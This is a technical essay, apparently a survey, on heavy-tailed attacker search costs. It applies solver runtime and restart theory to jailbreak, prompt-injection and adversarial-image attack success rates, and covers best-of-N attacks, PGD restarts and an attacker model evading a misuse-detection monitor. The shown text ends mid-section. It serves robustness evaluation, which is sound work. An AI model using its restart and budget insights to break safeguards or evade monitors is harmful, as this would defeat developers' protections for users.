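# Heavy-tailed attacker search costs and what they imply for robustness claims

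## Attack search, budgets and heavy tails

An AI model's robustness is how well it keeps working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it mostly by running their own attacks on models. An attacker targeting an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, changes the pixels slightly until the label is wrong. An attacker targeting a language model may reword a request the model should refuse until the model answers it (a jailbreak), or may hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while doing another task (a prompt injection).

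A human tester can attack a model by hand, but an automated attack uses a program to search for inputs that work. The program proposes an input, queries the model with it, judges the result and tries again, usually drawing on earlier results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models, meaning attacks that adjust to the defence they face, as a single four-step loop. Some of these attacks follow gradients, which show what small change to the input would help most. Others train a second language model to write better prompts, or repeatedly mutate prompts and keep the best ones. A cruder method, best-of-N, uses no feedback. It makes N independent attempts with random variations and needs only one to work. Developers also run such searches on their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses so that the company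 could fix them before wider deployment.

All of these searches involve chance, so the effort they take varies. One may succeed on the third query while another still hasn't succeeded after ten thousand. Robustness reports usually reduce this variation to one number, the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries. How much we can infer from that number about an attacker who makes more tries depends on whether the effort is heavy-tailed, meaning that very long searches are far more common than the typical search would suggest.

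### Targets, attempts and budgets

A target is one thing the attacker wants to achieve against one model, such as getting a particular harmful request answered or a particular image misclassified. An attempt is one try at a target, which the judge, a person or a model, labels a success or a failure. A run is one complete execution of a search algorithm, and it may take many steps.

The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of targets on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the word "attack" tends to obscure the fact that this rate counts targets rather than attempts. If attempts on a target are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking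 Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 0.01, where the chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90, though the individual attempts are no more effective. They also put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open language model. The success rate was 0% with one response per request and 50% with 100.

Those figures come from a judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100% after 100 responses, partly because it counted incoherent answers as successes. Such errors become more likely to affect a target's result as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly counts one failed response in 200 as a success, then over 100 independent attempts it will report about 39% of the targets that held as broken.

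The budget limits the attacker's effort on each target, and papers measure it in different units. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, allows the attacker 200 evaluations per benchmark case, each of which requires the defended system to work through a whole task. Nguyen and colleagues counted only one final response, but first ran a gradient-based attack for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or about 128,000 candidates in total. Their budget of one response therefore involved a very large amount of computation.

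Success rates at different budgets are not comparable, but researchers still compare them. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for a method that resamples answers under many settings, against 31% for a gradient-based attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% used the best of 392 responses per request and the 31% used only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Even if p is only 0.01, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time. Notation can also mislead. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also writes ASR with a number in brackets, but there a larger number means a stricter test, so the rate falls as the number rises. The stricter test is meant to weed out prompts that passed once by luck.

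### Waiting times and their tails

The time to success is the number of attempts, steps or units of cost the attacker uses before the first success. The survival function S(n) is the probability that no success has occurred by point n, so ASR@N for a set of targets is 1 minus the average of S(N) over those targets. The hazard rate is the chance of success at the next step, given none so far. Both terms come from the study of mortality, and "survival" here refers to the target.

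If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the hazard rate is always p and S(n) = (1 − p)^n. The time to success then has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, or an exponential one in continuous time. Both distributions are memoryless, so after a thousand failures the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function S(n) falls more slowly than any exponential. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, treats two such families that matter for search. In a power-law tail, S(n) falls like n^(−b), so each tenfold increase in n divides S(n) by 10^b, which is only about 3.2 for b = 0.5. The mean time to success equals the sum of S(n) over all n from zero upwards. For b of 1 or less, that sum grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. The average over a sample of searches then keeps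 growing as the sample grows, because occasionally one search is longer than all the others combined. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of n is normally distributed, has a milder tail. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply, and its mean is finite however large its spread parameter σ is.

The table applies the formulas in Lorenz to six distributions, each with a median of 100 attempts. The power-law rows use the generalised Pareto distribution, which starts smoothly at zero and has a power-law tail.

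| Time to success | Median | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 144 | 664 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 100 | 165 | 1,024 |
| Power law, b = 2 | 100 | 241 | 2,173 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 100 | 739 | about 10,500 |
| Power law, b = 1 | 100 | infinite | 9,900 |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | 100 | infinite | about 333,000 |

A test that stopped at 100 attempts would show 50% success in every row. The wide lognormal and the power law with b = 1 have nearly the same 99th percentile, although only the lognormal has a finite mean. They differ more at attempt counts that few test budgets reach. One search in 10,000 takes more than about 170,000 attempts under the lognormal and more than about a million under the power law.

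Knowing the mean also does not make up for not knowing the shape of the distribution. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, a study of randomised problem-solving programs, Hoos and Stützle (2013) consider a program with a mean running time of 100 seconds. If only the mean is known, one must wait 10,000 seconds to be 99% sure of a solution. If the standard deviation is also known to be 100 seconds, 1,100 seconds is enough. If the running time is known to be exponentially distributed, 460 seconds is enough.

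### Variation within a target and across targets

Times to success can vary because repeated runs on the same target differ, or because some targets are harder than others. *Stochasticity, heterogeneity, and variance in longevity in human populations* makes the same distinction for human lifespans, separating the variation that chance would produce even among people with identical risks from the variation due to differences in risk. The distinction matters for attacks because restarting, which means stopping an unfinished run and beginning again with fresh randomness, affects only the variation between runs on the same target.

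If half of all runs on a single target finish in 10 steps and the other half start badly and need 10,000, the mean is 5,005 steps. An attacker who abandons every unfinished run at step 10 and restarts needs only two runs on average, or 20 steps, because each restart draws a new starting point.

If half the targets have p = 0.1 at every attempt and the other half have p = 0.001, the pooled hazard rate is about 5% at the first attempt. After 50 failures, nearly all the easy targets have dropped out, and the pooled hazard rate for the rest is about 0.15%. p has not changed on any target, although the falling pooled rate makes the attack look less effective over time. Restarting doesn't help, because the attacker faces the same target with the same p. With enough groups, and p spread widely enough towards zero, a mixture can produce a true power law over the whole set while the time to success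 on each target remains geometric.

Demographers know this effect well. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released convicts, whose rate of reoffending falls with time. The rate can fall even if no individual reforms. If 80% of the convicts reoffend at a constant rate of 0.06 per period and 20% at a constant 0.01, the group's rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the high-risk people leave the group.

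Computer scientists met the same problem in research on solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical and combinatorial problems. Hoos and Stützle ran a randomised solver a thousand times on each of 100 logic problems. Running times on single problems of this type were close to exponential, and Lorenz notes that restarts neither help nor harm when the distribution is exponential. But the curve averaged over all 100 problems had an apparent best moment to restart, at about 750 steps. Hoos and Stützle explain this as an artefact of averaging, because a cutoff at that point favours the easy problems over the hard ones. An attacker who would accept any target could likewise benefit from giving up on hard targets and moving on to others, but this would not make the hard targets any easier to break.

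Gagliolo and Schmidhuber, in *Learning Restart Strategies*, distinguish the runtime distribution of a problem instance, which covers repeated runs on that instance, from that of a problem set, which covers runs that each tackle a different instance. They warn that when instances differ a lot, a restart rule fitted to the set will be suboptimal for each instance, although they expect it to remain useful when the instances are similar. In attack research, the instance is the target and the set is the benchmark. An experiment with one run per target yields only the distribution for the set, which mixes luck with differences in difficulty. Separating the two requires repeated runs on the same targets.

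Best-of-N attempts are independent and have a fixed success probability p on a given target, so the number of attempts until success on any one target is geometric. A heavy tail over the benchmark can therefore come only from differences between targets. When an attack builds on its own earlier steps, a heavy tail can come from those differences or from the search on a single target.

The spread of p also matters when its average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from two Llama 2 models, varying the randomness of the output. The average chance of success per response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses still rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

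### From 100 queries to 10,000

Suppose a report gives a model's attack success rate as 8% within 100 queries, where each query is one attempt. What can a reader infer from this about an attacker who can make 10,000 queries?

If all targets are equally hard and attempts are independent, p is about 0.00083 and an attacker with the larger budget breaks 99.98% of them. If 8% of the targets are easy and the rest are impossible, the attacker still breaks 8%. Power laws of the form used in the table give results in between, 77% with b = 0.5 and 39% with b = 0.1. All of these cases match the reported figure exactly. The power laws are also empirically plausible, since *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes success rates that follow power-law-like curves up to thousands of attempts.

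The assumption that all targets are equally hard can fail badly. In February 2026 Anthropic published success rates by number of attempts for prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the share still unbroken after 200 attempts would have been about one in 10^17, but it was more than one in five. Either the targets differed greatly in difficulty or the attempts on each were far from independent, and the two rates are not enough to tell which.

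When a target withstands the attack, the test gives only a lower bound on the time to success. Statisticians call such observations censored. In the 8% example, 92 of every 100 targets are censored at 100 queries, and some may have survived only because the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, describes an extreme case in which an automated attack on the defended model received no signal for telling better candidates from worse ones. The paper excludes those runs from its robustness results, on the ground that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

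## Heavy-tailed solver runtimes and the theory of restarts

Research on solvers provides some of the clearest evidence that runtimes on a single fixed target can be heavy-tailed. Researchers can easily rerun a program thousands of times on the same problem, and anyone can check whether a proposed solution is correct, so errors in judging success don't distort the results.

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied backtracking solvers, which build a solution one decision at a time. Such a solver gives a variable a value, works out the consequences and moves on to another. When it reaches a contradiction, it backtracks by changing an earlier decision. A heuristic scores the possible decisions, and the researchers modified three solvers to pick at random among those with equal or nearly equal scores. The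 solvers never explored the same part of the search space twice, so every run would eventually finish.

### Repeated runs on one problem

One type of test problem was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which no symbol appears twice in any row or column. Gomes and colleagues ran a solver 10,000 times on one 11-by-11 grid with 30% of its cells filled. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. The average number of backtracks kept fluctuating as the number of runs grew, while the median stayed at 1. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were still unfinished after a million.

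The researchers tested for a power law by plotting the survival function S(n) on log-log axes. If S(n) is proportional to n^(−b), then log S(n) equals a constant minus b log n, so the plot is a straight line with slope −b. An exponential tail bends downwards more and more steeply. The solvers' tails were nearly straight over several orders of magnitude. This test is informal, since a wide lognormal can also look straight over a limited range.

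They then estimated b with the Hill estimator, which sets a threshold, measures how far each longer run exceeds it on a logarithmic scale, and takes 1 divided by the average excess. They set the threshold so that the estimate used roughly the longest 30% of runs. Some runs were censored because the experiment stopped them before they finished, usually at a million backtracks. The researchers adapted the estimator to treat each censored run as at least as long as the longest finished one.

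| Problem | Runs | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
| Latin square, 11 by 11, 30% filled | 9,731 | 0.466 |
| Latin square, 15 by 15, 30% filled | 10,000 | 0.319 |
| Latin square, 15 by 15, 40% filled | 10,000 | 0.153 |
| Latin square, 30 by 30, 55% filled | 10,000 | 0.392 |
| School timetabling | 10,000 | 0.219 |
| Delivery planning, solver Satz | 1,442 | 0.360 |
| Delivery planning, solver Relsat | 1,000 | 0.670 |
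| Register allocation (a step in compiling programs) | 10,000 | 0.102 |

All eight exponents are below 1, so the mean would be infinite if the power law continued forever. At b = 0.102, halving the share of unfinished runs takes about 900 times as many backtracks. The standard errors are at most 0.017, but they are calculated assuming a power-law tail. The tail must end, because a finite problem allows only finitely many decisions. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge this and call the tails truncated. The true means are therefore finite, but they depend on runs far longer than the experiment could observe.

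The paper uses "heavy-tailed" only for power laws with b below 2, which excludes the lognormal. Most of the solvable problems that needed substantial search still met this definition. Some easy problems did not, nor did any of the unsolvable ones, where a solver has to rule out every possibility before it can stop.

On the delivery problem, Relsat's runtimes had a lighter tail than Satz's, probably because Relsat uses the contradictions it finds to avoid similar dead ends. Walksat, a different kind of solver, had no heavy tail on the same problem. Whether runtimes are heavy-tailed therefore depends on both the solver and the problem, and a problem that is very hard in one run may be easy in the next.

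### How rare mistakes produce a power law

The 2000 paper offers an informal explanation. In many problems a few critical variables largely determine the rest. A run that sets them well at the start finishes quickly, but one that sets them badly may try an enormous number of values for the other variables before it backtracks to the original mistake.

Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, turned this idea into a derivation. Suppose a run takes a wrong branch, one that contains no solution, and must search all of it before leaving. Let D be the depth of the branch, meaning the number of decisions along its longest path. The derivation makes two assumptions:

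- Deep branches are exponentially rare, so P(D > d) = e^(−ad) for some rate a.
- The cost of leaving a branch grows exponentially with its depth, so T = e^(cD) for some rate c.

The cost exceeds t exactly when the depth exceeds (ln t)/c. The survival function is therefore

S(t) = P(D > (ln t)/c) = e^(−a(ln t)/c) = t^(−a/c).

This is a power law with b = a/c. If each extra level halves the chance that a branch goes that deep and doubles the work needed to leave it, then a and c both equal ln 2 and b = 1, the largest value for which the mean is infinite. If the work quadruples instead, b falls to 0.5. The mean is infinite whenever the work grows at least as fast with depth as the probability shrinks.

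Both assumptions are necessary. If cost grew linearly with depth, the runtime would be exponentially distributed. If cost still grew exponentially but depth were normally distributed, the runtime would be lognormal. The derivation counts only one wrong branch, but a run can enter several, so the result is a lower bound on the survival function.

The 2005 study tested the derivation on randomly generated constraint problems that were small enough for every run to finish. The researchers ran a simple backtracking solver at least 10,000 times on each problem and recorded the wrong branches it entered. On one problem, the estimated rate a was 0.408 and each extra level multiplied the cost by 4.83, which predicts b = 0.26; the value measured from the runtimes was 0.27. On another problem, the prediction was 0.439 and the measured value was 0.443. Both predictions are close, but the paper reports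 the comparison for only two problems, and the exponential fitted the depths less well than it fitted the costs.

The heavy tail disappeared when the researchers tightened the constraints enough. Almost every run was then long, and the depths of wrong branches no longer followed an exponential distribution. Loosely constrained problems were usually easy, but some runs on them were longer than any on the tightly constrained ones. Gomes and colleagues found that more efficient solvers had heavy tails over a wider range of problems, extending closer to the hardest ones.

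### Local search has milder tails

Walksat, a local search solver, starts with a random value for every variable and changes one variable at a time, usually to reduce the number of violated constraints. It doesn't have to search all of a wrong branch before leaving it, so the derivation above doesn't apply. Studies of such solvers more often report lognormal or Weibull runtimes. The Weibull survival function is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k the shape. When k is below 1, the distribution is heavy-tailed but has a finite mean.

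In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) ran the local search solver probSAT 300 times on each of 1,632 random logic problems. They fitted several distributions to the runtimes on each problem and tested the goodness of fit. The Weibull distribution passed on 93.7% of the problems, the lognormal on 78% and the exponential on 52%.

The generalised Pareto, which can have a power-law tail, passed on 85%, so the test does not rule out power laws. It does not show that the means are infinite either, because this family also includes the exponential, which has a finite mean. With 300 runs per problem, the data contain almost no information about runs rarer than one in 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also weak in the tails, as Wörz and Lorenz (2021) point out in criticising an earlier study.

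Their own experiments support the lognormal for how average difficulty varies between versions of a formula, not for how single runs vary on one version. They created 5,000 logically equivalent versions of each formula by adding redundant conditions, ran a solver 100 times on each version and took the average.

The test rejected the lognormal on 5 of 230 formulas for one solver, about what chance would produce, and on 7 of 55 for probSAT, more than chance would explain. Where the lognormal fit the longest runtimes poorly, they were usually more common than it predicted. In a later version of the work, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) preferred the Johnson SB distribution, which has a finite maximum and approaches the lognormal as that maximum grows.

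Lorenz cites other studies that found lognormal runtimes, including one on genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter candidate solutions and keep the better ones. The evidence for finite means is therefore broad, but most of it comes from how well curves fit the bulk of the data rather than the far tail.

### The expected cost with a cutoff

The simplest restart strategy stops every run that has not succeeded by a fixed cutoff t and starts a new one. Let T be the time a run would take if nobody stopped it. Each run then costs min(T, t) and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ t). Let C(t) be the expected total cost until the first success. The first run costs E[min(T, t)] on average. With probability P(T > t) it fails, and the search is back where it started, with the same expected cost ahead of it:

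C(t) = E[min(T, t)] + P(T > t) × C(t).

Solving for C(t) gives

C(t) = E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t).

The formula assumes that restarting is free and that each run uses fresh, independent randomness.

Suppose a run takes 10 steps with probability 0.1 and 10,000 steps otherwise. Without restarts, the mean is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,001 steps. With restarts at a cutoff of 10 steps, one run in ten succeeds, so the search takes 10/0.1 = 100 steps on average. The chance that it is still unfinished after 1,000 steps, or 100 runs, is 0.9^100, about one in 38,000. Without restarts, that chance is 90%.

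A badly chosen cutoff can be worse than never restarting. With a cutoff of 9, no run succeeds. Any cutoff from 10 to 998 takes fewer steps on average than never restarting, and a cutoff of 999 breaks even. A cutoff of 5,000 takes about 45,000 steps on average, five times as many as never restarting, because it abandons long runs halfway through.

Restarting a solver at a fixed cutoff removes the heavy tail, as long as some runs finish before the cutoff. If T is the runtime of a single run and t is the cutoff, the chance that m runs in a row all fail is P(T > t)^m, which falls geometrically as m grows. Gomes and colleagues prove this in the appendix of their 2000 paper. In one of their experiments, on a 20-by-20 Latin square with 5% of the cells filled, about 70% of runs failed to finish within 300 backtracks. When the solver restarted every 4 backtracks, the failure rate within 300 total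 backtracks was about 0.01%.

They also tried a range of cutoffs on a larger delivery problem and averaged the total cost over 100 searches for each.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Share of runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

The best cutoff was 16, although fewer than 1% of runs finished that soon. Runs stopped at 16 were so short that the hundred or so failures before each success hardly mattered. Raising the cutoff from 16 to 250 doubled the success rate but made each failure about 16 times as long. In such cases the best cutoff is far below the median runtime, so restarts help by exploiting an unusual number of very short runs as well as by avoiding very long ones.

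The original solver, without randomness, took 108 minutes on this problem. With random decisions and restarts, it took 95 seconds on average. The randomized solver also averaged 165 seconds on a circuit design problem that the original had not finished after 24 hours. Both comparisons are between an average and a single run that may have been unlucky. On another planning problem, where the researchers found no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

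### When restarts help

Restarts don't reduce the expected runtime when runs are memoryless. If T is exponential with rate λ, then E[min(T, t)] = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ and P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt). The expected total runtime with restarts at cutoff t is the first divided by the second, which is 1/λ for every t, the same as the mean without restarts. The same is true of independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, where the expected number of attempts is 1/p for any cutoff.

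Restarts do harm if the hazard rate rises over time, because they throw away progress. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, give the example of a runtime distributed uniformly between two limits. The best cutoff is then the upper limit, which means never restarting.

Lorenz gives an exact condition in terms of the quantile function Q(p), the time by which a share p of runs have finished. If the cutoff is Q(p), the average cost of one run, E[min(T, Q(p))], has two parts. Runs that finish in time contribute the integral of Q(u) from 0 to p, and the rest contribute (1 − p)Q(p). Dividing the sum by p gives the expected total cost. If the mean E[T] is finite, restarts therefore help if and only if there is some p below 1 for which

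(1 − p)Q(p) + ∫₀ᵖ Q(u) du < p × E[T].

The same formula gives a quicker way to check whether restarts help. No run lasts longer than the cutoff Q(p), so the expected total runtime is at most Q(p)/p. If the cutoff is the median, half the runs succeed and the expected total runtime is at most twice the median. Restarts therefore help whenever the median is less than half the mean. If the mean is infinite, any cutoff that gives some chance of success makes the expected total runtime finite.

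The table below applies the cutoff formula to the six distributions from the previous section, each with a median of 100.

| Time to success | Mean without restarts | Lowest mean with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 144 | 144 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 165 | 147 |
| Power law, b = 2 | 241 | 121 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 739 | 72 |
| Power law, b = 1 | infinite | 100 |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | infinite | 67 |

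The median check detects the benefit in the last four rows but misses it for the narrower lognormal, where the best cutoff reduces the expected runtime by about 11%. The heaviest tail has the longest expected runtime without restarts and the shortest with them, partly because all six distributions have the same median, so those with more very long runs also tend to have more very short ones. For the three power laws, the expected runtime approaches its lower limit as the cutoff shrinks towards zero. Real runs need some minimum time to succeed, so Lorenz and Nickerl add a minimum runtime to the distribution before they calculate a cutoff.

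A more general result covers long-tailed distributions, which include power laws, lognormals and Weibull distributions with k below 1. A distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed extra time y, the ratio P(T > x + y)/P(T > x) approaches 1 as x grows, so a run that has already lasted long enough will almost certainly last more than y longer.

Lorenz and Wörz prove that restarting at some cutoff lowers the expected runtime of a solver whose runtime distribution is long-tailed with a continuous density f, if either the mean is infinite or the hazard rate and t² × f(t) both approach limits as t grows. As far as they know, the second condition excludes only contrived examples.

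This is because the hazard rate of such a distribution falls towards zero. A run continued for a short time δ succeeds in that time with probability of about δ times the hazard rate. A success saves the expected time a new run would take, which is at most E[T]. Once the hazard rate is below 1/E[T], continuing takes more time than it saves on average.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain. For a lognormal, Lorenz finds that restarts save very little time until σ exceeds about 0.8. At σ = 0.7, a badly chosen cutoff can easily add more time than the best one would save. In such cases he suggests not restarting if the estimate of σ is uncertain. Restarts can also save a lot of time without a long tail. In the example with runs of 10 or 10,000 steps, no run is longer than 10,000, and restarts still cut the expected runtime by a factor of 90.

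The gain from restarts also gives indirect evidence about the tail. When Lorenz and Nickerl chose the best cutoff for each of their 1,632 problems in hindsight, probSAT became only 1.39 times as fast on average. Infinite-mean tails like those of the backtracking solvers would usually have produced far larger gains. Lorenz and Nickerl also trained a model to predict a suitable cutoff for unseen problems, which made the solver 1.06 times as fast overall and about 1.21 times as fast on hard problems.

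### Restarting without knowing the distribution

If the runtime distribution is known, the best schedule uses the same cutoff for every run. Each failed run leaves the search where it began, so the best cutoff for the first run is also the best for the next. In practice the distribution is usually unknown, and a cutoff that is slightly too short may prevent any run from succeeding.

In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a schedule that works for any distribution. Its cutoffs begin

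1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

Every time the search has completed two runs of the same length, it makes one of twice that length. The first 15 runs include eight with a cutoff of 1 step, four with a cutoff of 2, two with a cutoff of 4 and one with a cutoff of 8. If none succeeds, the search has spent 8 steps at each length. Because the schedule divides its time roughly equally among the lengths, it gives a substantial share to runs close to the best cutoff, whatever that is. The time spent on other lengths is lost, but the number of lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time.

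If restarting at the best fixed cutoff takes L steps on average, Luby's schedule takes at most a constant times L log L steps on average. The three researchers also proved that no schedule chosen without knowledge of the distribution can guarantee an improvement on this bound of more than a constant factor. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies the same theory to robot path planning, where a single run may otherwise take an extremely long time.

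The constant can matter a lot. In the example with runs of 10 or 10,000 steps, Luby's schedule takes about 660 steps on average if its unit is one step, compared with 9,001 without restarts and 100 with restarts every ten steps. If the unit is ten steps, the average falls to about 174, because the search no longer wastes time on runs too short to succeed. Gomes and colleagues found in 2000 that the schedule often converged too slowly in practice.

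A natural alternative is to multiply the cutoff by a fixed factor after every failure. Wu and van Beek, in *On Universal Restart Strategies for Backtracking Search*, prove that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best fixed cutoff. Suppose half of all runs finish in one step and the other half never finish. A fixed cutoff of one step succeeds after two steps on average. If the cutoff instead doubles after each failure, each successive failed run is half as likely as the one before but twice as long. Each therefore adds the same amount to the expected runtime, which is infinite.

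The same paper gives a reason such schedules often work well anyway. If runtimes without restarts follow a power law, restarting with geometrically growing cutoffs makes the survival function fall faster than any power law, so the mean runtime becomes finite.

Ashur and Har-Peled describe a simpler method with nearly the same guarantee as Luby's. Before each run, the searcher picks a cutoff t at random, with probability proportional to 1/t². Several computers can do this without coordinating their schedules. They also suggest pausing unfinished runs and resuming them when a longer run is due, which avoids repeating work.

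### One schedule for many problems

The schedules so far are for repeated runs on one problem. Someone who has to solve many problems may want a single schedule for all of them. One danger of pooling the runtimes to calculate the best cutoff is that the combined distribution can have a misleading best time to restart, like the averaged curves of Hoos and Stützle discussed earlier.

Wu and van Beek construct a more extreme case with six problems. A run has a 1/8 chance of solving them in 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps respectively, and otherwise takes a million steps. The best cutoff for the pooled runtimes is one step, because it gives the fewest expected steps per success. But those successes all come from the easiest problem, and a search with that cutoff would never solve any of the other five. This happens even when the pooled distribution is known exactly, so more data would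 not prevent it.

Switching to a new problem at each restart would avoid the failure, but Wu and van Beek argue that this is rarely realistic because solver users usually want every problem solved.

Schedules that keep trying longer runs avoid permanent failure, but they still need tuning. With its default settings, Luby's schedule used 2.39 times as much computation on the six problems as not restarting. After Wu and van Beek adjusted its unit and growth factor, it used 0.42 times as much as not restarting. The tuned schedule still used about 2.5 times as much computation as the best cutoff for each problem.

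Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007), in *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, treat choosing one restart schedule for a set of problems as an optimisation problem. If the runtime distribution of each problem is known, their offline algorithms find an approximately optimal schedule for the set. They also bound how well a schedule learned from training problems will work on new ones, and give online algorithms that adapt the schedule as problems arrive.

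## Whether a single attack run is heavy-tailed

Researchers found heavy-tailed solver runtimes by running the same program thousands of times on the same problem. Testing an attack this way would take thousands of runs against one target. This is closest to feasible with image classifiers, because each run takes little compute and wrong labels are easy to detect. Experiments on language models have mostly used few runs per target, short runs, or both.

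### Random starts against image classifiers

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on image classifiers. It starts from a random point within a permitted distance of the original image and repeatedly moves in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so raising the loss lowers q. If a step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside it. Each restart uses a new random point.

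*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) used PGD to test several recently proposed defences. Two of these were logit squeezing, which trains a classifier to keep its raw scores for all labels small, and clean logit pairing, which trains it to give similar scores to different images. For comparison, the paper also tested adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images.

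The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly under attack. The tuned runs used more and larger steps than the default runs. The last column counts an image as broken if any restart succeeded.

| Images and defence | One default run | One tuned run | Many tuned runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 (10,000 runs) |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 (10,000 runs) |
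| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 (10,000 runs) |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 (100 runs) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 (100 runs) |

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a later tuned attack run succeeded on 87% of the images that logit squeezing had protected against an earlier one. For adversarial training, the figure was about 5%.

To see why restarts mattered so much, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on single images, using the classifier trained with clean logit pairing. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, on each histogram. Above that loss, the correct label has a probability below 0.1. The other nine MNIST labels then share more than 0.9, so at least one of them is more probable than the correct label, and the run has fooled the classifier. On some images, only runs with a good starting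 point passed the mark.

The researchers also plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss. A run that climbs to the wrong one can get stuck there. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) says that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, that is, in the region from which following the gradient leads to an altered image that fools the classifier.

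Suppose that for some image these basins cover a thousandth of the permitted region. A single run will miss them 99.9% of the time, and 100 runs will all miss them 90% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the chance that all of them miss is about one in 22,000. A researcher who runs the attack once will therefore almost certainly record the image as robust, even though an attacker could almost certainly break it by restarting enough times.

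These runs resemble the solver runs in which an early mistake makes the search much longer. But every run stopped after a fixed number of steps, 200 in the tuned MNIST attack, so the data cannot show whether longer runs would have had a power-law tail.

Each restart is independent, so the number of runs needed to break any one image has a geometric distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. The fall from 39.0% to 5.0% is therefore not itself evidence of a heavy tail on single images. If each run had the same 61% chance of breaking every image, fewer than one image in 10,000 would have survived ten runs. About one in 20 survived 10,000 runs, so the chance must have differed greatly between images.

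Other classifiers are much less sensitive to the starting point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that the final loss was well concentrated across 100,000 restarts, with no extreme outliers. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 57.4% of images correctly under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack. With 1,000 restarts of the longer attack, the figure fell to 52.9%. This test used only 1,000 images, so sampling error of a point or two could account for some of the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that researchers did not yet routinely use restarts when evaluating defences.

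Gradient attacks therefore do not always produce a long tail of failed runs. The tail was most pronounced with defences that made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

### Repeating the first step

An attacker language model can also get stuck refining an unpromising approach when a fresh start would work better. Google DeepMind researchers tested this while developing probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect misuse.

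In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker model up to ten steps to obtain a harmful answer to a cybersecurity request. At each step, the attacker could see its earlier attempts, whether each had got past the monitor, and whether each had jailbroken the model. An attempt succeeded only if the monitor missed it and an automated judge found the answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The researchers ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests, with different random seeds.

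They compared these adaptive runs with an attacker who simply repeats the first step. If M of the 20 runs on a request succeeded at the first step, the estimated chance of at least one success in k independent repetitions is

1 − (1 − M/20)^k.

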